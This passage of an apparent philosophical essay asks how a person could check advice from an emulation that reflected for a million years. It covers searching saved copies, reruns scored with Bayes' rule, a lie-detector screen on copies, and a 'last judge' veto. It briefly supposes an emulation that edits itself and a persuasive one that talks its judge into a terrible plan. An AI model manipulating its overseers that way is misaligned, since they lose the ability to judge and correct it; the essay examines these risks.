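Ruth could ask for the argument in steps small enough to check one at a time. This would expose factual mistakes, gaps in the logic and assumptions that she had overlooked. But checking the steps can't make her accept the conclusion, as another of Carlsmith's cases shows. Giovanni thinks that it is wrong to let a child drown to save an expensive suit, that it is fine to buy a suit instead of giving the money to save a distant child, and that the two cases are morally the same. He can use logic to work out that at least one of these beliefs is false, but not which. If the emulation shows that Ruth's principles of fairness imply a birth lottery, she can accept the lottery or give up one of the principles, and her disgust may be a good reason to give one up.

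Ruth could also question the emulation's earlier selves, if the operators had saved them. One copy per century makes 10,000 copies. If the emulation's opinion of the lottery changed only once, she could find the century when it changed by interviewing at most 14 of them. She would start with the middle copy and keep halving the range, moving later if the copy still opposed the lottery and earlier if it didn't. She might find that the emulation changed its mind after living among thousands of families it had simulated, or that it had lost a simulated child in that century and edited itself to stop the grief. The second discovery would be a strong reason to distrust everything it later concluded about parents.

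The method works much less well on gradual change. If the emulation gradually came to accept the idea over half a million years, the search will still pick out one century, but nothing special will have happened in it. Each copy may also approve of the next, as each Gandhi approved of taking the next pill, so the approval of every copy wouldn't show that Ruth should accept the last one.

Small steps are more reliable early on. A reader of Carlsmith's essay argued that people can often trust a slightly improved version of themselves, such as one who isn't busy fending off a catastrophe, to choose the next improvement. The reader accepted that the obvious improvements run out after a few steps and that hard questions about values remain. Ruth may therefore learn most from the latest copy she can still understand and has good reason to trust. It could explain what the copies after it thought,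 as a student a few years ahead can explain a difficult lecture.

Another reader suggested a precaution for dangerous lines of thought. Copies would follow the line of thought in a locked room and write down their conclusion. A supervising copy would read it only if all of them passed a lie-detector test in which they denied having met any harmful idea. The test would catch a copy that knew something had gone wrong, but a copy that had been fooled would pass because it would believe its own denial.

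### Ten more runs

Ruth could also have the operators make ten new emulations from the original scan and let each reflect for a million years. The operators would vary the conditions, since identical runs would only repeat the first result. One emulation might live in a city and another on a farm, and they would read different books. The ten could run side by side, so the test would take one more year.

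The post co-written by crazy88 describes a similar arrangement, drawing on Bostrom's idea of a parliament, for working out what one person would want. Simulated versions of the person start from different times in her life and develop along different paths, and some of them then vote and bargain. This deals with Sobel's worry about conflicting advice from different times, and no version has to live several lives and forget them. A commenter thought there could never be too many voices, and that only the hardware would limit how many could be modeled. But no member of the parliament would have all the experience needed to compare every life, and if most paths led to madness, most members chosen at random would be mad and would control the vote.

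Suppose that all ten new emulations also recommend the lottery. Ruth considers three explanations for the first emulation's advice. It may have reflected soundly, it may have a bias that all the runs share, or its conclusion may have depended on accidents. She thinks that sound reflection would make all ten agree with the first run with probability 0.9, and that a shared bias would do so with the same probability. If each run's conclusion were as good as a coin toss, the probability would be one in 1,024. With invented starting probabilities, Bayes' rule gives these results:

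| Explanation | Before the reruns | If all ten agree | If any disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound reflection | 30% | 50% | 6.5% |
| Shared bias | 30% | 50% | 6.5% |
| Accident | 40% | 0.1% | 87% |

Agreement practically rules out accident. Ruth's confidence in the emulation rises from 30 to 50 percent, and her confidence in a shared bias rises by the same amount. Agreement was equally likely under both explanations, so it can't favour one over the other. A hundred reruns wouldn't help either, if their results were also equally likely under both.

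To tell whether the advice is sound or biased, the operators have to change whatever might be causing the bias. Ruth suspects that the emulations place little value on families because none of them raised a child. She could ask for ten more runs in which every emulation raises one. If childlessness explains their advice, she might put the chance that all ten recommend the lottery again at 20 percent, compared with 90 percent if the advice is sound. If all ten do recommend it, the chance that the advice is sound rises from 50 to 82 percent.

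This test deals only with the bias that Ruth thought of. If the scan missed something that makes parents love their children, or if Ruth resents her own parents without acknowledging it, every run will inherit the fault. Emulations of other people could reveal a bias peculiar to her, but not one that all humans share or one that comes from software used for every emulation. Carlsmith mentions a stranger possibility, that the reruns agree perfectly because some idea is so captivating that it takes over every version of a person that reflects for long enough, however carefully they try to avoid it.

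Disagreement is easier to interpret, though it doesn't have to mean that anyone reasoned badly, since sound reflection may lead to different conclusions from the same starting point. In that case Ruth's original values don't settle the lottery question, and she has little reason to let the first emulation decide it for her. The test also raises a moral concern, because twenty extra runs would mean twenty million more years of somebody's experience.

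### The last judge

The remaining safeguard is to give a present-day person a veto. For coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky suggested a "last judge" who would look at the outcome before the AI acted on it and could stop the AI but not change its plan. The judge therefore couldn't use the position to get the future she personally wanted, only to keep things as they are.

A last judge would be good at catching gross failures. If the emulation had gone mad and wanted to turn everyone into paperclips, Ruth would not need to follow its reasoning to stop it. She would be much worse at telling whether a conclusion she found repugnant was mistaken or true. A devout villager in 1700, shown a modern city where people of every religion and none live as neighbours, might have vetoed it in horror.

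What the judge hears also matters. If Ruth sees only the plan, the emulation can't talk her into anything, but she has little besides her disgust to judge it by. If she hears the arguments too, she might learn why the plan is right, but a persuasive emulation could persuade her to accept a terrible one. Several judges could divide the work, with some seeing only the outcome and others taking their time over written arguments for and against it. They would still have to decide what to do when the two groups disagreed.

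If Ruth vetoed every answer that shocked her, the million years would be pointless, because she would do what she had already intended whether or not the emulation agreed with her. She would be wise to write down, before the emulation starts, what evidence would persuade her to accept an answer she hated. If she waits until she has heard the answer, she can always find a reason to ask for one more test.

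How much evidence she needs depends on what happens if the advice is wrong. Suppose a worldwide lottery would do 10 units of good if the emulation is right and 100 units of harm if it is wrong, because families that have lost their babies can't get those years back. She should approve it only if she is more than about 91 percent confident (100/110). The reruns with children left her 82 percent confident, so she should veto the plan. A trial among volunteers in one town might do 2 units of good or 2 of harm, so she would need to be just over 50 percent confident. She could reasonably allow it if the volunteers understood what they were agreeing to and could withdraw. The trial would show how the children fared and whether the parents came to love them, but people could watch the town for decades and still disagree about whether the lottery was right.
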